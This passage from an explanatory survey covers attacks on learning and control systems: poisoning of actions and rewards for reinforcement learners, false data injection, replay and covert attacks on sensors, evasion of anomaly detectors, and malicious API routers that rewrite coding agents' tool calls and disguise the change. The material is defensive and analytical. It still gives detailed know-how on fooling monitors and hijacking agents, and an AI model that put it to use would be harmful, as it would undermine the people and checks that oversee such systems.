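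Another attack requires fewer interventions because it never alters the action that the attacker wants. Suppose the car has a third option, not braking, which earns 0.1. The attacker lets every gentle braking command through and replaces every other command with "don't brake". The learner now records 0.1 for hard braking, 0.4 for gentle braking and 0.1 for not braking, so it settles on gentle braking. After that, the attacker rarely has to intervene, and the car actually does brake too gently.

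This wouldn't have worked with only two options. The worst replacement for hard braking would have been gentle braking, so both would have appeared to earn 0.4. Liu and Lai's results therefore require that, in every situation, some action is worse than the one chosen by the target policy, the behaviour the attacker wants to teach.

### How many actions the attacker has to change

Liu and Lai measure the attacker's effort by the cost, the number of actions changed, and the failures by the loss, the number of times the learner chooses something other than the target action. First they consider an attacker who knows exactly how the environment works. Whenever the learner departs from the target, this attacker substitutes the worst action with probability *α* and the target action otherwise. Their first theorem states that

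expected cost ≤ expected loss ≤ *R*(*T*)/(*α*Δ).

Here Δ is the smallest gap in value between the target action and the worst one, and *R*(*T*) is an upper limit on the learner's regret over *T* steps. Regret is the total reward a learner misses by not behaving optimally from the start.

Under attack, the target looks like the best policy, and the learner appears to lose at least *α*Δ on average each time it departs from it. These losses add up to no more than the learner's regret, so the expected number of departures is at most the regret divided by *α*Δ. In the example with three options, Δ is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If *α* is 1 and the learner's regret is at most 90 over a million steps, the attacker can expect to change no more than 300 actions, or 0.03% of them.

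An efficient learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. It quickly stops choosing actions that seem bad. This usually helps, but it means less work for an attacker who falsifies the feedback.

The second theorem covers an attacker who knows neither the environment nor the learning method and can only watch the situations, actions and rewards go by. This attacker estimates which actions are worst while carrying out the attack. If a task has *S* situations, *A* actions and *H* steps per round, then with probability at least 1 − 4*p* the cost and the loss are at most

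*H*(*R*(*T*) + 2*H*²√(*R*(*T*) log(1/*p*)))/Δ + 307*SAH*⁴ log(2*SAT*/*p*)/Δ².

*R*(*T*) is now a bound on a stricter kind of regret, which compares the learner with the best policy in each round separately. The second term accounts for finding the worst actions. A third theorem applies the attack to UCB-H, a standard learning method, and shows that the cost and the loss grow only with the logarithm of *T*.

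These formulas describe how the attacker's effort grows, but they are nearly useless for predicting an actual number. Liu and Lai simulated a ring of ten positions with five possible moves, ten steps per round and a billion rounds. Average rewards ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so Δ was at most 0.6. The second term alone then comes to more than 12 billion changed actions, although the run had only 10 billion steps. The simulated attack changed far fewer. Against all three learning methods tested, the number of changed actions and the attacker's loss grew with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the attack performed almost as well as the one by an attacker who knew everything.

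The proofs cover only tasks with a finite list of situations and actions, but real brakes and steering accept a continuous range of commands. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes action attacks as especially hard to notice when commands are continuous, since small deviations can add up over time. It also covers newer methods that search a continuous range for damaging actions without knowledge of the learner.

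A system that has stopped learning can still carry out false commands. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) tested drones whose control policies no longer changed in flight. An attacker overwrote the commands in the drone's memory after the policy had produced them. Each command sets the drone's forward, sideways and vertical movement and its overall speed.

| Controller | Missions completed, one part altered | Crashes, one part altered | Missions completed, all four altered |
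|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 40% | 47% | 0% |
| ARMOR, a policy hardened against false sensor data | 50% | 36% | 0% |
| ASGARD | 95% | 0% | 67% |

These drones received accurate feedback, but it wasn't enough on its own. ASGARD adds a small network, the monitor, between the policy and the motors. In training, a first version of the monitor has access to information about the attack. A second version learns to imitate the first using only the drone's recent movements and commands, which are all it will have in flight. The monitor depends on accurate reports of those movements, and Salehi and Pattabiraman did not study attacks on the sensors. An attacker who could also falsify the position readings might well mislead the monitor.

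### False rewards

An attacker who can falsify the reward doesn't need a third option. In the two-option example, the attacker lets the car brake hard but reports a reward of 0.3 instead of the true 0.8. Gentle braking, with its true reward of 0.4, then appears better.

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, examined this attack for Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running estimate for each action in each situation. They use costs, which the learner tries to keep low, instead of rewards. The estimate *Q* for an action is its immediate cost plus the expected future cost of acting as well as possible afterwards, multiplied by a discount factor *β* below 1:

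*Q*(*i*, *a*) = *c*(*i*, *a*) + *β* Σⱼ *p*(*i*, *j*, *a*) min_b *Q*(*j*, *b*),

where *p*(*i*, *j*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from situation *i* to situation *j*.

Suppose the car keeps meeting the same crossing, where hard braking has a cost of 0.2 and gentle braking a cost of 0.6, with *β* = 0.9. Then *Q* is 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.0 for hard braking and 0.6 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 2.4 for gentle braking, so the car brakes hard. If the attacker reports the cost of hard braking as 0.7, *Q* becomes 6.1 for hard braking and 6.0 for gentle braking, and the car learns to brake gently.

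Huang and Zhu prove that Q-learning still converges under attack, provided that the false costs are bounded and the attacker always reports the same cost for the same action in the same situation. They call such an attack stealthy. Nothing in the learner's data reveals the attack, but measuring the costs independently would.

Their first theorem shows that if no reported cost is off by more than *δ*, no estimate ends up off by more than *δ*/(1 − *β*). Small enough lies therefore can't change the learned behaviour, and the paper calls the range of such lies the robust region. In the example, the two estimates are 0.4 apart, so at least one would have to move by 0.2 or more before the system could prefer gentle braking. Lies smaller than 0.2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.02 can't move either estimate that far.

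The second theorem gives the exact condition for success. Let *V*†(*i*) be the total discounted cost, according to the false reports, of following the attacker's target policy from situation *i*. The learner adopts that policy if and only if the reported cost *c̃* of every other action satisfies

*c̃*(*i*, *a*) > *V*†(*i*) − *β* Σⱼ *p*(*i*, *j*, *a*) *V*†(*j*).

The right-hand side is the cost at which taking action *a* once and then following the target policy would be as good as following that policy from the start. With a single recurring situation, the condition requires only that gentle braking appear to have a lower cost than hard braking. The attacker has to shift one cost by more than 0.4, or both by more than 0.2. The robust region guarantees safety only for shifts up to 0.02, so in this example it understates the car's real resistance by a factor of ten.

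Huang and Zhu's third theorem concerns attackers who can falsify costs in only some situations. Such an attacker may still control behaviour in the others, because a learner judges an action partly by where it leads. If a car receives falsely high costs for one road, it will learn to turn off at the junction before it, even though every cost reported at the junction is accurate. Whether the attacker can do this regardless of the true costs depends on how actions lead from one situation to another and on the discount factor, which sets how much weight the learner gives to future costs.

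Prior training doesn't protect a system that keeps learning. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an attack on a neural network that had already learned to balance a pole on a cart by moving the cart left or right. As the network kept training, the attacker altered its rewards, aiming to make it perform as badly as possible. *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024) describes a more powerful attacker, who sits between the learner and its environment and falsifies both the reward and the report of the resulting situation. This attacker doesn't need to know the learning method.

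The effects of false feedback can also spread from one device to others. According to the research overview in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), attacks now exist on federated reinforcement learning, in which many devices learn separately and merge their results. If a fleet of cars learned this way, false feedback to a few of them could affect the rest.

### Tasks that resist cheap lies

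Most of this research looks for attacks that succeed. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also identifies when no attack can succeed with limited changes to the rewards. An attack meets this standard if the learner follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of rounds, while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

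Their result applies to linear tasks, in which the rewards and the probabilities of each next situation are weighted sums of known features of the current situation and action. They calculate *ε**, the largest margin by which false rewards could make the target policy look better than every alternative while keeping the rewards for the target's own actions unchanged and all rewards within their normal limits. An attack can succeed with little tampering if and only if *ε** is greater than zero.

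The braking example shows why a task might resist attack. Suppose the learner represents each option by a single feature, braking strength, which is 0.5 for gentle and 1 for hard braking. The true reward is 0.8 times the strength, which gives 0.4 and 0.8, as before. If the attacker leaves the reward for gentle braking alone, the learner infers from each gentle stop that a unit of strength is worth 0.8, so hard braking should earn 0.8. The margin *ε** is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The attacker can report poor results for hard braking, but the learner keeps coming back to it, and the attacker has to falsify the result again each time. If the learner instead kept a separate record for each option, nothing it learned about gentle braking would contradict the false reports about hard braking, and the attack would work with relatively few of them.

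Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call tasks of the first kind intrinsically robust because even a standard learner with no defences resists small attacks. This robustness depends partly on how the learner represents the task. It is also always relative to a target policy, so a task can be robust against one target and vulnerable to another.

They also tested the condition on standard nonlinear test environments, using a trained linear approximation of each. Environments that the calculation classed as robust were much harder to poison than those it classed as vulnerable. They add that a result for the approximation may not hold for the original environment.

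It is also unclear how much a large total would deter a man in the middle. An attacker who controls the reward channel can falsify the ten-thousandth message about as easily as the first. The total matters mainly if each false message adds to the risk of discovery, which depends on whether anyone is checking.

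## When can falsified data not be told from real data?

Defenders usually check feedback by predicting each reading and comparing the prediction with the reading that arrives. If the difference, called the residual, is large, it triggers an alarm. This catches careless falsification, but an attacker who knows how the defender makes the predictions can sometimes choose false data that match them as well as real data would. Lowering the alarm's threshold doesn't help in that case.

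### The residual test

Suppose a car's three speed sensors read 20, 20 and 14 m/s. The best-fitting estimate is their average, 18 m/s. The residuals are 2, 2 and −4, and their squares sum to 4 + 4 + 16 = 24.

Whether a squared residual of 24 is suspicious depends on how noisy the sensors are. If each sensor's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, genuine readings produce a squared residual above 6.9 about once in a million tests. At 20 tests a second, a threshold of 6.9 would give one false alarm about every 14 hours of driving, and a value of 24 would set off the alarm at once.

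Small falsifications can pass under any threshold. Ignoring noise, an attacker who falsifies one sensor can shift its reading by 3.2 m/s without pushing the residual above the threshold of 6.9, which moves the estimate by 1.1 m/s. With two sensors, the attacker can move the estimate by 2.1 m/s. With all three, the attacker can move it by any amount, because if every sensor reads 14 m/s, the estimate is 14 m/s and the residual is zero.

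### A falsification that leaves the residual unchanged

The attacker can leave the sensors' natural noise in place. Suppose the genuine readings are 20.3, 19.8 and 19.9, with an average of 20 and a sum of squared residuals of 0.14. Subtracting 6 from each gives 14.3, 13.8 and 13.9. The average falls to 14, but the sum of squared residuals is still 0.14.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general version of this. A grid's control centre can't measure everything it needs to know, so it works out the unknown quantities from its meters, using the model

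*y* = *Hx* + *e*.

Here *y* is the list of *m* meter readings, *x* is the list of *n* unknown quantities (the state), and *e* contains the meters' errors. The matrix *H* describes how each reading depends on each unknown. The control centre calculates the best-fitting estimate *x̂* and raises an alarm if the size of *y* − *Hx̂* exceeds a threshold.

Now suppose the attacker adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is the error they want to cause in the estimate. The best-fitting estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the new residual is

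(*y* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *y* − *Hx̂*.

If the genuine readings would have passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large *c* is. In the car, *H* is a column of three ones and *c* is −6, so the attacker subtracts 6 from every sensor's reading. Power engineers already had more elaborate methods for finding groups of bad readings that are consistent with one another, but those methods also rely on the residual, so they fail in the same way.

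The attack is difficult because *a* must be zero for every meter the attacker doesn't control. Liu and colleagues show that controlling any *m* − *n* + 1 meters is enough. For the car this is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3, so the attacker needs all of them. A grid is more vulnerable because each meter depends on only a few nearby unknowns, so a few well-chosen meters may be enough. In a simulation of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker who wanted to shift one quantity by a specific amount needed only 10 meters in most cases.

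An attacker who can't choose which meters to compromise needs far more of them. With control of a random 30%, some attack was possible in about 60% of the trials on that grid and in about 10% on a smaller one with 490 meters. The attacker also has to know *H*, which power companies usually keep secret. Liu and colleagues used a simplified linear model of the grid. With the full nonlinear equations, the two *Hc* terms would cancel only approximately.

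### Readings that have to fit the commands

The test above treats each moment separately. In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) call such a test a static monitor and compare it with a dynamic monitor, which also uses a model of how the system changes over time. A dynamic monitor would catch the sudden shift in the three speed sensors, because a car can't drop from 20 to 14 m/s between readings 50 milliseconds apart. It would also catch a gradual fall in the readings if nobody was braking.

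Pasqualetti and colleagues define an undetectable attack as one that produces the same measurements as some normal operation of the system. In symbols,

*y*(*x*₁, *a*, *t*) = *y*(*x*₂, 0, *t*) at every time *t*,

where the left side gives the measurements that start from state *x*₁ under attack *a*, and the right side gives those that start from state *x*₂ without an attack. The dead brake that reports deceleration meets this definition, because the reported speed falls just as it would with a working brake. A monitor that receives only the commands and the speed readings has nothing to go on.

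In a car with three speed sensors, an attacker who controls all three sensors but not the brake can make the readings 6 m/s too low for the whole trip, but can't make the error grow without contradicting the commands. To do that, the attacker must also control the brake.

Some undetectable attacks alter only the commands, not the feedback. For example, an attacker could make a car's front brakes work harder and its rear brakes work less hard by the same amount. The car would slow down as ordered, so the speed sensors would show nothing unusual while the front brakes overheated. Control engineers call this a zero dynamics attack, because something changes inside the system with zero effect on the measurements.

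These definitions assume perfect predictions, but real predictions have errors that an attacker can exploit. A 3% slope changes a car's acceleration by about 0.3 m/s². A monitor that tolerates unexpected slopes of this size must also tolerate a false speed reading that drifts by 0.3 m/s every second. After 20 seconds, the reading would be off by 6 m/s. An emergency stop lasts only about three seconds, enough for about 1 m/s of drift, so an attacker would have to start well before the stop to build up a larger error.

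RoboTack, Jha and colleagues' program for altering camera images, also kept its shifts within the range of ordinary error. Each was at most one standard deviation, but they all went the same way. Ten shifts of the maximum size add up to ten standard deviations, while the sum of ten independent errors has a standard deviation only 3.2 times that of a single error. A test on the sum could detect the attack, but genuine errors would also reach that total in about one in 640 sets of ten. At 15 images a second, that is a false alarm about every seven minutes, which is far too often for a system that brakes in response. Real detection errors also tend to persist from one image to the next, so false alarms would be more frequent than this calculation suggests.

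### What replay and covert attacks require

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli developed the theory of replay attacks on control systems in 2009. According to CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, an attacker can replay old readings while interfering with a system without knowing how the system works. The attacker needs to know only that the system is in a steady state, where one stretch of readings looks much like another.

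Whether the recording passes a residual test depends on the controller. When playback starts, the controller's estimate of the state differs from the estimate it had at the time of the recording, so its predictions don't quite match the old readings. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, give the condition under which this mismatch disappears. For a controller that bases its commands on a Kalman filter's estimate, each step multiplies the mismatch by

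(*A* + *BL*)(*I* − *KC*).

*A* describes how the state changes by itself, *B* how commands affect it, and *C* how the sensors measure it. *L* turns the estimate into a command, *K* is the weight the filter gives to a new reading, and *I* is the identity matrix, which is 1 for a single quantity. If *A*, *B* and *C* are all 1, *L* is −0.5 and *K* is 0.6, the product is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. After four steps, only 0.16% of the mismatch is left. If the product were greater than 1, the mismatch would grow until the replay could be detected.

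Replay is harder during emergency braking because the vehicle is not in a steady state. Readings recorded at a steady cruise would not match the brake command, and a recording of an earlier stop would have to begin at the right speed and the right moment.

In a covert attack, which Smith (2011), in *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems*, introduced, the attacker calculates the false readings while the attack is going on. For a linear system, let *G* stand for the way the readings respond to commands, so that normally *y* = *Gu*. The attack then takes three steps:

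1. The attacker adds *μ* to the command, so the actuator receives *u′* = *u* + *μ*.
2. The system responds with *y* = *G*(*u* + *μ*) = *Gu* + *Gμ*.
3. The attacker calculates *Gμ* from their own model of the system and subtracts it, so the controller receives *y′* = *Gu*.

The controller can't tell falsified readings from real ones when they are exactly the readings its own command would have produced. Suppose a car is doing 20 m/s, the controller orders braking at 6 m/s², and the attacker reduces this to 2 m/s². After one second the car is doing 18 m/s. The attacker subtracts 4 and reports 14 m/s, as the controller's model predicts. The attacker doesn't need to know how the controller makes decisions, because the decision function *f* doesn't appear in the calculation.

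Attackers do need an accurate model of the car. If worn brakes deliver only 90% of the deceleration ordered, the car is doing 18.2 m/s after one second, and an attacker who doesn't know about the wear reports 14.2 m/s. Full braking with the same worn brakes would have slowed the car to 14.6 m/s, so a defender who knew about the wear would find a residual of 0.4 m/s. The attacker's model therefore has to be about as good as the defender's.

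*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) compares such attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system, how much data they can read, and how much they can disrupt. The table lists the main requirements.

| Attack | What the attacker has to know | What the attacker has to control |
|---|---|---|
| False data injection (*a* = *Hc*) | How each reading depends on the state | Every sensor whose reading *a* changes |
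| Replay | That the system is in a steady state | The readings, and some way of doing damage |
| Zero dynamics | How the system responds to commands | Some of the commands, and in some cases sensors too |
| Covert | How the system responds to commands | Some of the commands, and every reading they affect |

### How many sensors have to be genuine

A large residual shows that something is wrong, but not which readings are false. If a car is doing 20 m/s and an attacker makes two of its three sensors read 14, the squared residual is 24 again, and the genuine sensor is the one that disagrees with the other two.

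*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) proved that no method can guarantee recovering the true state once an attacker controls half the sensors. For almost all linear systems with *p* sensors, a defender can correct for at most *p*/2 − 1 (rounded up) false sensors, which is one out of three or four, and two out of five or six. The next table shows an example with four sensors and a true speed of 20 m/s.

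| False sensors | Readings | Do the readings disagree? | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 20, 20, 14 | Yes | 20 m/s, which is right |
| 2 | 20, 20, 14, 14 | Yes | 20 and 14 m/s are equally good |
| 3 | 20, 14, 14, 14 | Yes | 14 m/s, which is wrong |
| 4 | 14, 14, 14, 14 | No | 14 m/s, which is wrong |

With two false sensors, both speeds explain the readings equally well. A rule that chose 20 would be right here, but wrong if the true speed were 14 and the attacker controlled the other pair. Fawzi and colleagues give the exact condition for avoiding this ambiguity. A defender can correct for *q* false sensors if and only if any two different starting states would lead to different readings on more than 2*q* sensors. Collecting readings over more time steps can raise the number of sensors that differ, but only until there are as many steps as the state has components.

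When the condition holds, the defender can find the true state by looking for the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data. This search can be impractically slow with many sensors, so Fawzi and colleagues use an easier calculation that minimises the total size of the residuals instead of the number of sensors that disagree. For a single speed, the result is the median. If the true speed is 20 m/s and the sensors read 20, 20 and 14 m/s, the median is correct, whereas the average is 18 m/s.

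Pasqualetti and colleagues reach the same limit in a different way. They prove that an attacker can prevent the defender from identifying *k* false components if and only if an undetectable attack exists on at most 2*k* components. With four identical speed sensors, a static monitor misses an attack only if all four are false, so falsifying two is enough to leave the defender unsure which sensors to believe.

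The proof by Fawzi and colleagues treats all sensors as equally trustworthy and allows any starting state. A defender who knew that the attacker could not reach one particular sensor could rely on that sensor. But the number of sensors can also overstate how well a system is protected. Fawzi and colleagues point out that their attack on a sensor could equally be an attack on the link that carries its readings. An attacker who controls a link shared by all four sensors can therefore falsify the readings from all of them.

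### A secret signal in the command

A defender can also test the system actively. In physical watermarking, the controller adds a small random signal to its command and checks that the effect appears in the feedback:

*u* = *u*\* + Δ*u*,

where *u*\* is the command it would otherwise send and Δ*u* is the secret watermark. Weerakkody and colleagues compare this to a nonce, a random number that one party sends to another to make sure that the reply is fresh.

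Suppose a cruising car's controller tosses a coin every second to decide whether to change the car's acceleration by +0.3 or −0.3 m/s². Over that second, the speed should change by an extra 0.3 m/s in the same direction. A replayed recording contains the effects of old tosses, so it matches the current toss only half the time. The chance that it matches for 20 seconds in a row is about one in a million. Real readings are noisy, so a practical detector measures how strongly the feedback correlates with these random changes, called the watermark, instead of requiring a perfect match.

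An emergency stop is too short for this test. A car braking from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² stops in 3.3 seconds, which allows three coin tosses at one a second, and a recording would match all three by chance one time in eight. Ten tosses a second would give more chances to detect the recording, but each would change the speed by only 0.03 m/s, which is hard to find among sensor errors of 0.5 m/s. The car could run the test while cruising, but the attacker could wait until it brakes to start the recording.

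The watermark also makes the control worse, because it pushes the system away from the best command. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) write in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* that the defender improves detection by "conceding control performance". Weerakkody and colleagues measured this on a model of four water tanks with two pumps and two level sensors. They gave the control a score that combines squared deviations from the target with squared pumping effort, so a higher score is worse, and tried watermarks that raised it by up to 100%. Stronger watermarks made detection more likely. In their illustration of a replay attack, the watermark raised the score by 30%, with a false alarm rate of 5%. If the whole score came from deviations, a 30% increase would mean that the typical deviation grew by about 14%.

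Some methods reduce the loss of control performance that watermarking causes. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) limit how often the controller adds a watermark and use the current probability of an attack to decide when to add one. In *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems*, Somarakis, Goyal and colleagues (2024) make the watermark from the system's own estimated state, with a random delay, and apply the method to a temperature control example.

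Watermarking fails against an attacker who can read the commands, because they can work out the watermark's effect and add it to the false readings. This is a serious weakness on a CAN bus, where every unit can read every message. A covert attacker doesn't need to know that the watermark exists. They subtract only the effect of their own interference from the real readings, so the controller still finds the watermark's effect in them.

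Pasqualetti and colleagues prove more generally that adding a test signal to a linear system can't expose an attack that would otherwise be undetectable, because the system's response is the sum of its responses to the attack and to the signal. They conclude that replay attacks, which a test signal does expose, are not the worst case a defender has to consider.

One defence is to make the system harder to model. Weerakkody and colleagues connected the water tanks to an additional system with its own sensors, whose behaviour changes at every step according to a secret random sequence. In a simulation, an attacker added a constant voltage to the pumps and tried to subtract the effect from all the readings. The attack was easy to detect if the attacker knew only the probabilities used to generate the sequence, but an attacker who knew the sequence itself could significantly change the water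 levels without being noticed.

Gallo, Anand and colleagues (2025) instead disguise the signals in transit with secret filters whose settings change over time (*Switching multiplicative watermark design against covert attacks*). In their simulation, well-chosen settings reduced the damage a covert attacker could do. Such filters protect the signals, but they would not expose a physical attack such as heating a temperature sensor.

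### Hiding from a learned detector

Writing equations for an entire water network is laborious, so some detectors learn its normal behaviour from data. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) tested such detectors. The main one was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings and reproduces abnormal ones less accurately. The difference between the readings and their reproduction is the residual. The detector raised an alarm if the average squared residual exceeded a level that 99.5% of the training data had stayed below.

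Erba and colleagues compared three ways of hiding an attack that was already disturbing the water supply:

- In a replay, the attacker sent readings recorded at the same time of day on an earlier day.
- In the iterative attack, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. They repeatedly picked the reading with the largest residual and tried other values from its normal range, until the detector classified the data as safe.
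- In the learning-based attack, the attacker knew only the general type of detector. They trained their own autoencoder on intercepted normal readings and used it to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

The researchers measured recall, the share of attacked time steps that the detector flagged. In the first comparison, the attacker could change every reading.

| Concealment | Recall, simulated network (43 readings) | Recall, real test facility (82 readings) |
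|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| Iterative | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Learning-based | 0.14 | 0.31 |

Even without concealment, the detector missed 40% of the time steps under attack in the simulated network and 32% in the test facility. At the test facility, the learning-based attack took an average of 5 milliseconds per time step and the iterative attack took 0.6 seconds. New readings arrived every second. The learning-based attack also worked against two detectors with other network designs.

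An attacker may need to change only a few readings to avoid detection. At the test facility, the iterative attack reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by changing only 4 of the 82. Replaying a few readings is riskier, because old values from some sensors may not fit the current values from the rest. In the simulated network, replaying selected readings increased recall until the attacker replayed 40 of the 43. But when the attacker replayed only the readings that passed through one controller, recall fell from 0.60 to 0.36. These results don't support Erba and colleagues' general conclusion that replay backfires unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings. Which readings the attacker controls seems to matter as much as how many.

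The learning-based attack also needed little data. With only 16 hours of normal readings from the test facility, 5% of the full set, it reduced recall to 0.24, compared with 0.31 when it used all the data. Erba and colleagues then ran the detector live at the facility while they carried out five manipulations of the equipment. The detector caught four of the five when nothing concealed them, and none when either the iterative or the learning-based attack did. However, the researchers simulated the changes to the readings instead of intercepting the readings on the network.

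In all these tests, the control centre neither sent test signals nor authenticated the readings. Erba and colleagues expect that authenticating every sensor's signal would stop an attacker from changing readings at the plant but would somewhat impair normal operation. An attacker who broke into the computer that runs the detector could still change the readings there.

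## Can the same attack be made on language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model take actions as well as write text. The model replies to a request with a tool call, a structured instruction such as "run the tests" or "install this package". Software on the user's computer carries out the call and sends the result back to the model, which then chooses its next step.

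A language-model agent has the same decision loop. The tool call is the command *u*, the software that executes it is the actuator, and the result is the feedback *y*. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider coding agents the most serious case because their tools run shell commands and install software with the developer's authority.

An attacker between the model and the user's computer can change these messages much as an attacker with access to a car's wiring can. Getting into that position is often easier than in a car, because many users send all their traffic through a middleman they chose.

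### How a router gets into the middle

An API router is a service that accepts requests from agents and forwards them to any of several model providers. Users get one account for many models, a fallback when a provider fails, often a lower price, and sometimes access from regions where providers restrict it. OpenRouter, one of the large ones, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, according to Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*

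The agent opens an encrypted connection to the router. The router decrypts the request, picks a provider, and opens a second encrypted connection to it. Outsiders can't read the traffic on either connection, but the router can read every prompt, tool call and result. In Dolev and Yao's first example, the saboteur Z had to trick B into encrypting the secret for Z, but the router needs no such trick because the agent already encrypts everything for it.

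Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* that users who choose a router agree to let it read their traffic, but not to let it change what their agent executes. Nothing in the connection stops the router from making such changes. Fu and colleagues distinguish routers from network man-in-the-middle attacks because nobody has to defeat the encryption, while Xie and colleagues call a router a man in the middle by design. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since both accounts describe a router that sits between two communicating parts and can rewrite their messages.

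The router also carries the feedback, because the agent sends each tool result to the model with its next request. A malicious operator therefore controls both *u′* and *y′*. They could change which package the agent installs, then edit the result to show the package the model requested. This is the covert attack from control theory, but the attacker needs plausible text, which a language model can write, rather than an accurate model of a physical process. In Luo and colleagues' attack, the router sends the altered reply back to the same model, at the user's expense, to rewrite the surrounding explanation to fit the change.

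An attacker also has plenty of time to do this. Average turns in Fu and colleagues' attack experiments took between 15 and 50 seconds, whereas a delay of half a second matters a great deal to a braking car.

### What 428 routers did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, examined 28 paid routers, bought on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and 400 free ones collected from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a blog post by the software developer Crosley (2026), the researchers opened an account with each router, ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment, executed every tool call that came back, and watched for suspicious network connections and file changes. They also let planted credentials pass through the routers and checked whether anyone used them.

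| What happened | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| The router replaced a tool call's command or software package with a malicious one | 1 | 8 |
| It did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

Nine routers (2.1%) altered tool calls. Between 18 and 27 routers (4.2% to 6.3%) altered or misused traffic in some way, depending on how much the groups overlap. One of the 28 paid routers was bad, but this sample is too small to show whether paying makes a user safer, since the true rate for paid routers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 18%.

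Reading messages was the more common abuse here, although it seemed nearly harmless in a braking loop. An agent's traffic can contain passwords, keys and private files, and a router can copy them without changing any messages.

The count of nine is probably too low for this sample. One router did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests. Another altered commands only when the agent was working on a project written in the programming languages Rust or Go and running commands without asking the user. A short test would have missed both, and other routers may have had triggers that the researchers never set off.

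The sample doesn't represent routers in general, though. Most of it came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the free routers mainly used two open-source templates. Liu and colleagues didn't test OpenRouter or the routing services of the large cloud companies.

Routers can also form chains. A reseller may buy access from an aggregator, which buys it from another service, and the user knows only the reseller. If three routers in a chain each had an independent 2.1% chance of altering tool calls, the chance that at least one did would be about 6%.

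The researchers set up poorly secured routers as decoys to see how honest users end up on compromised paths. Other operators found the decoys and began sending customers' traffic through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure text, and exposed 99 credentials in 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without asking for approval.

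An honest operator's software can also be compromised. In March 2026, attackers slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router. The code had access to every request and response on affected systems, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. Luo and colleagues say the incident shows how much damage a compromised router can do, but they note that the attack put malicious code in the software package and did not rewrite responses.

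### What agents do with an altered call

Liu and colleagues found that altered calls reached four agent programs in a valid format in at least 99.6% of tests. A permission prompt might still stop the programs from running these calls.

Fu and colleagues tested that next step on four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls and inserted each into three real programming tasks, for 1,200 runs per configuration. In some runs the router replaced the model's whole reply. In others it added the malicious call to the genuine ones, rewrote the explanation to match, or generated a new reply that blended the model's answer with the malicious call.

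No agent blocked a malicious call in any of these variants, even in more restrictive modes. Claude Code has a planning mode that is supposed to be read-only, but in these tests the restriction existed only as an instruction to the model. The model followed it, but the router inserted a call the model had never made. Some agents send risky actions to a second model for review, but those requests went through the same router.

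The users might not have noticed either, because the share of tasks completed successfully fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The tests covered one set of attacks on three tasks, with automatic approval or automated review. Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions one by one.

Luo and colleagues examined an attack that is harder to notice, in which the altered call makes a reasonable-looking edit to code. In one case, the model returned a correct fix for Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The router changed one line so that the program no longer neutralised untrusted text before displaying it, which lets an attacker run code in visitors' browsers. All the ordinary tests still passed, and the agent reported a verified fix.

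Across 60 attempts at such Django fixes, with five models, the altered code failed a hidden security test 69.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% without the attack. Luo and colleagues write in their introduction that the public tests still passed in those cases, but in their results they report a pass rate of 51.7% under attack. So at most 51.7% of attempts could have both passed the public tests and hidden a vulnerability.

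They also overstate how hard the attack is to detect, writing that a check made afterwards can't distinguish an altered reply from a genuine one. A statistical test of whether the text came from the expected model flagged 54.2% of the altered runs, at a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. Rewriting the explanation also roughly doubles the tokens used in that turn, which a careful user could spot on the bill.

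### Why this isn't prompt injection

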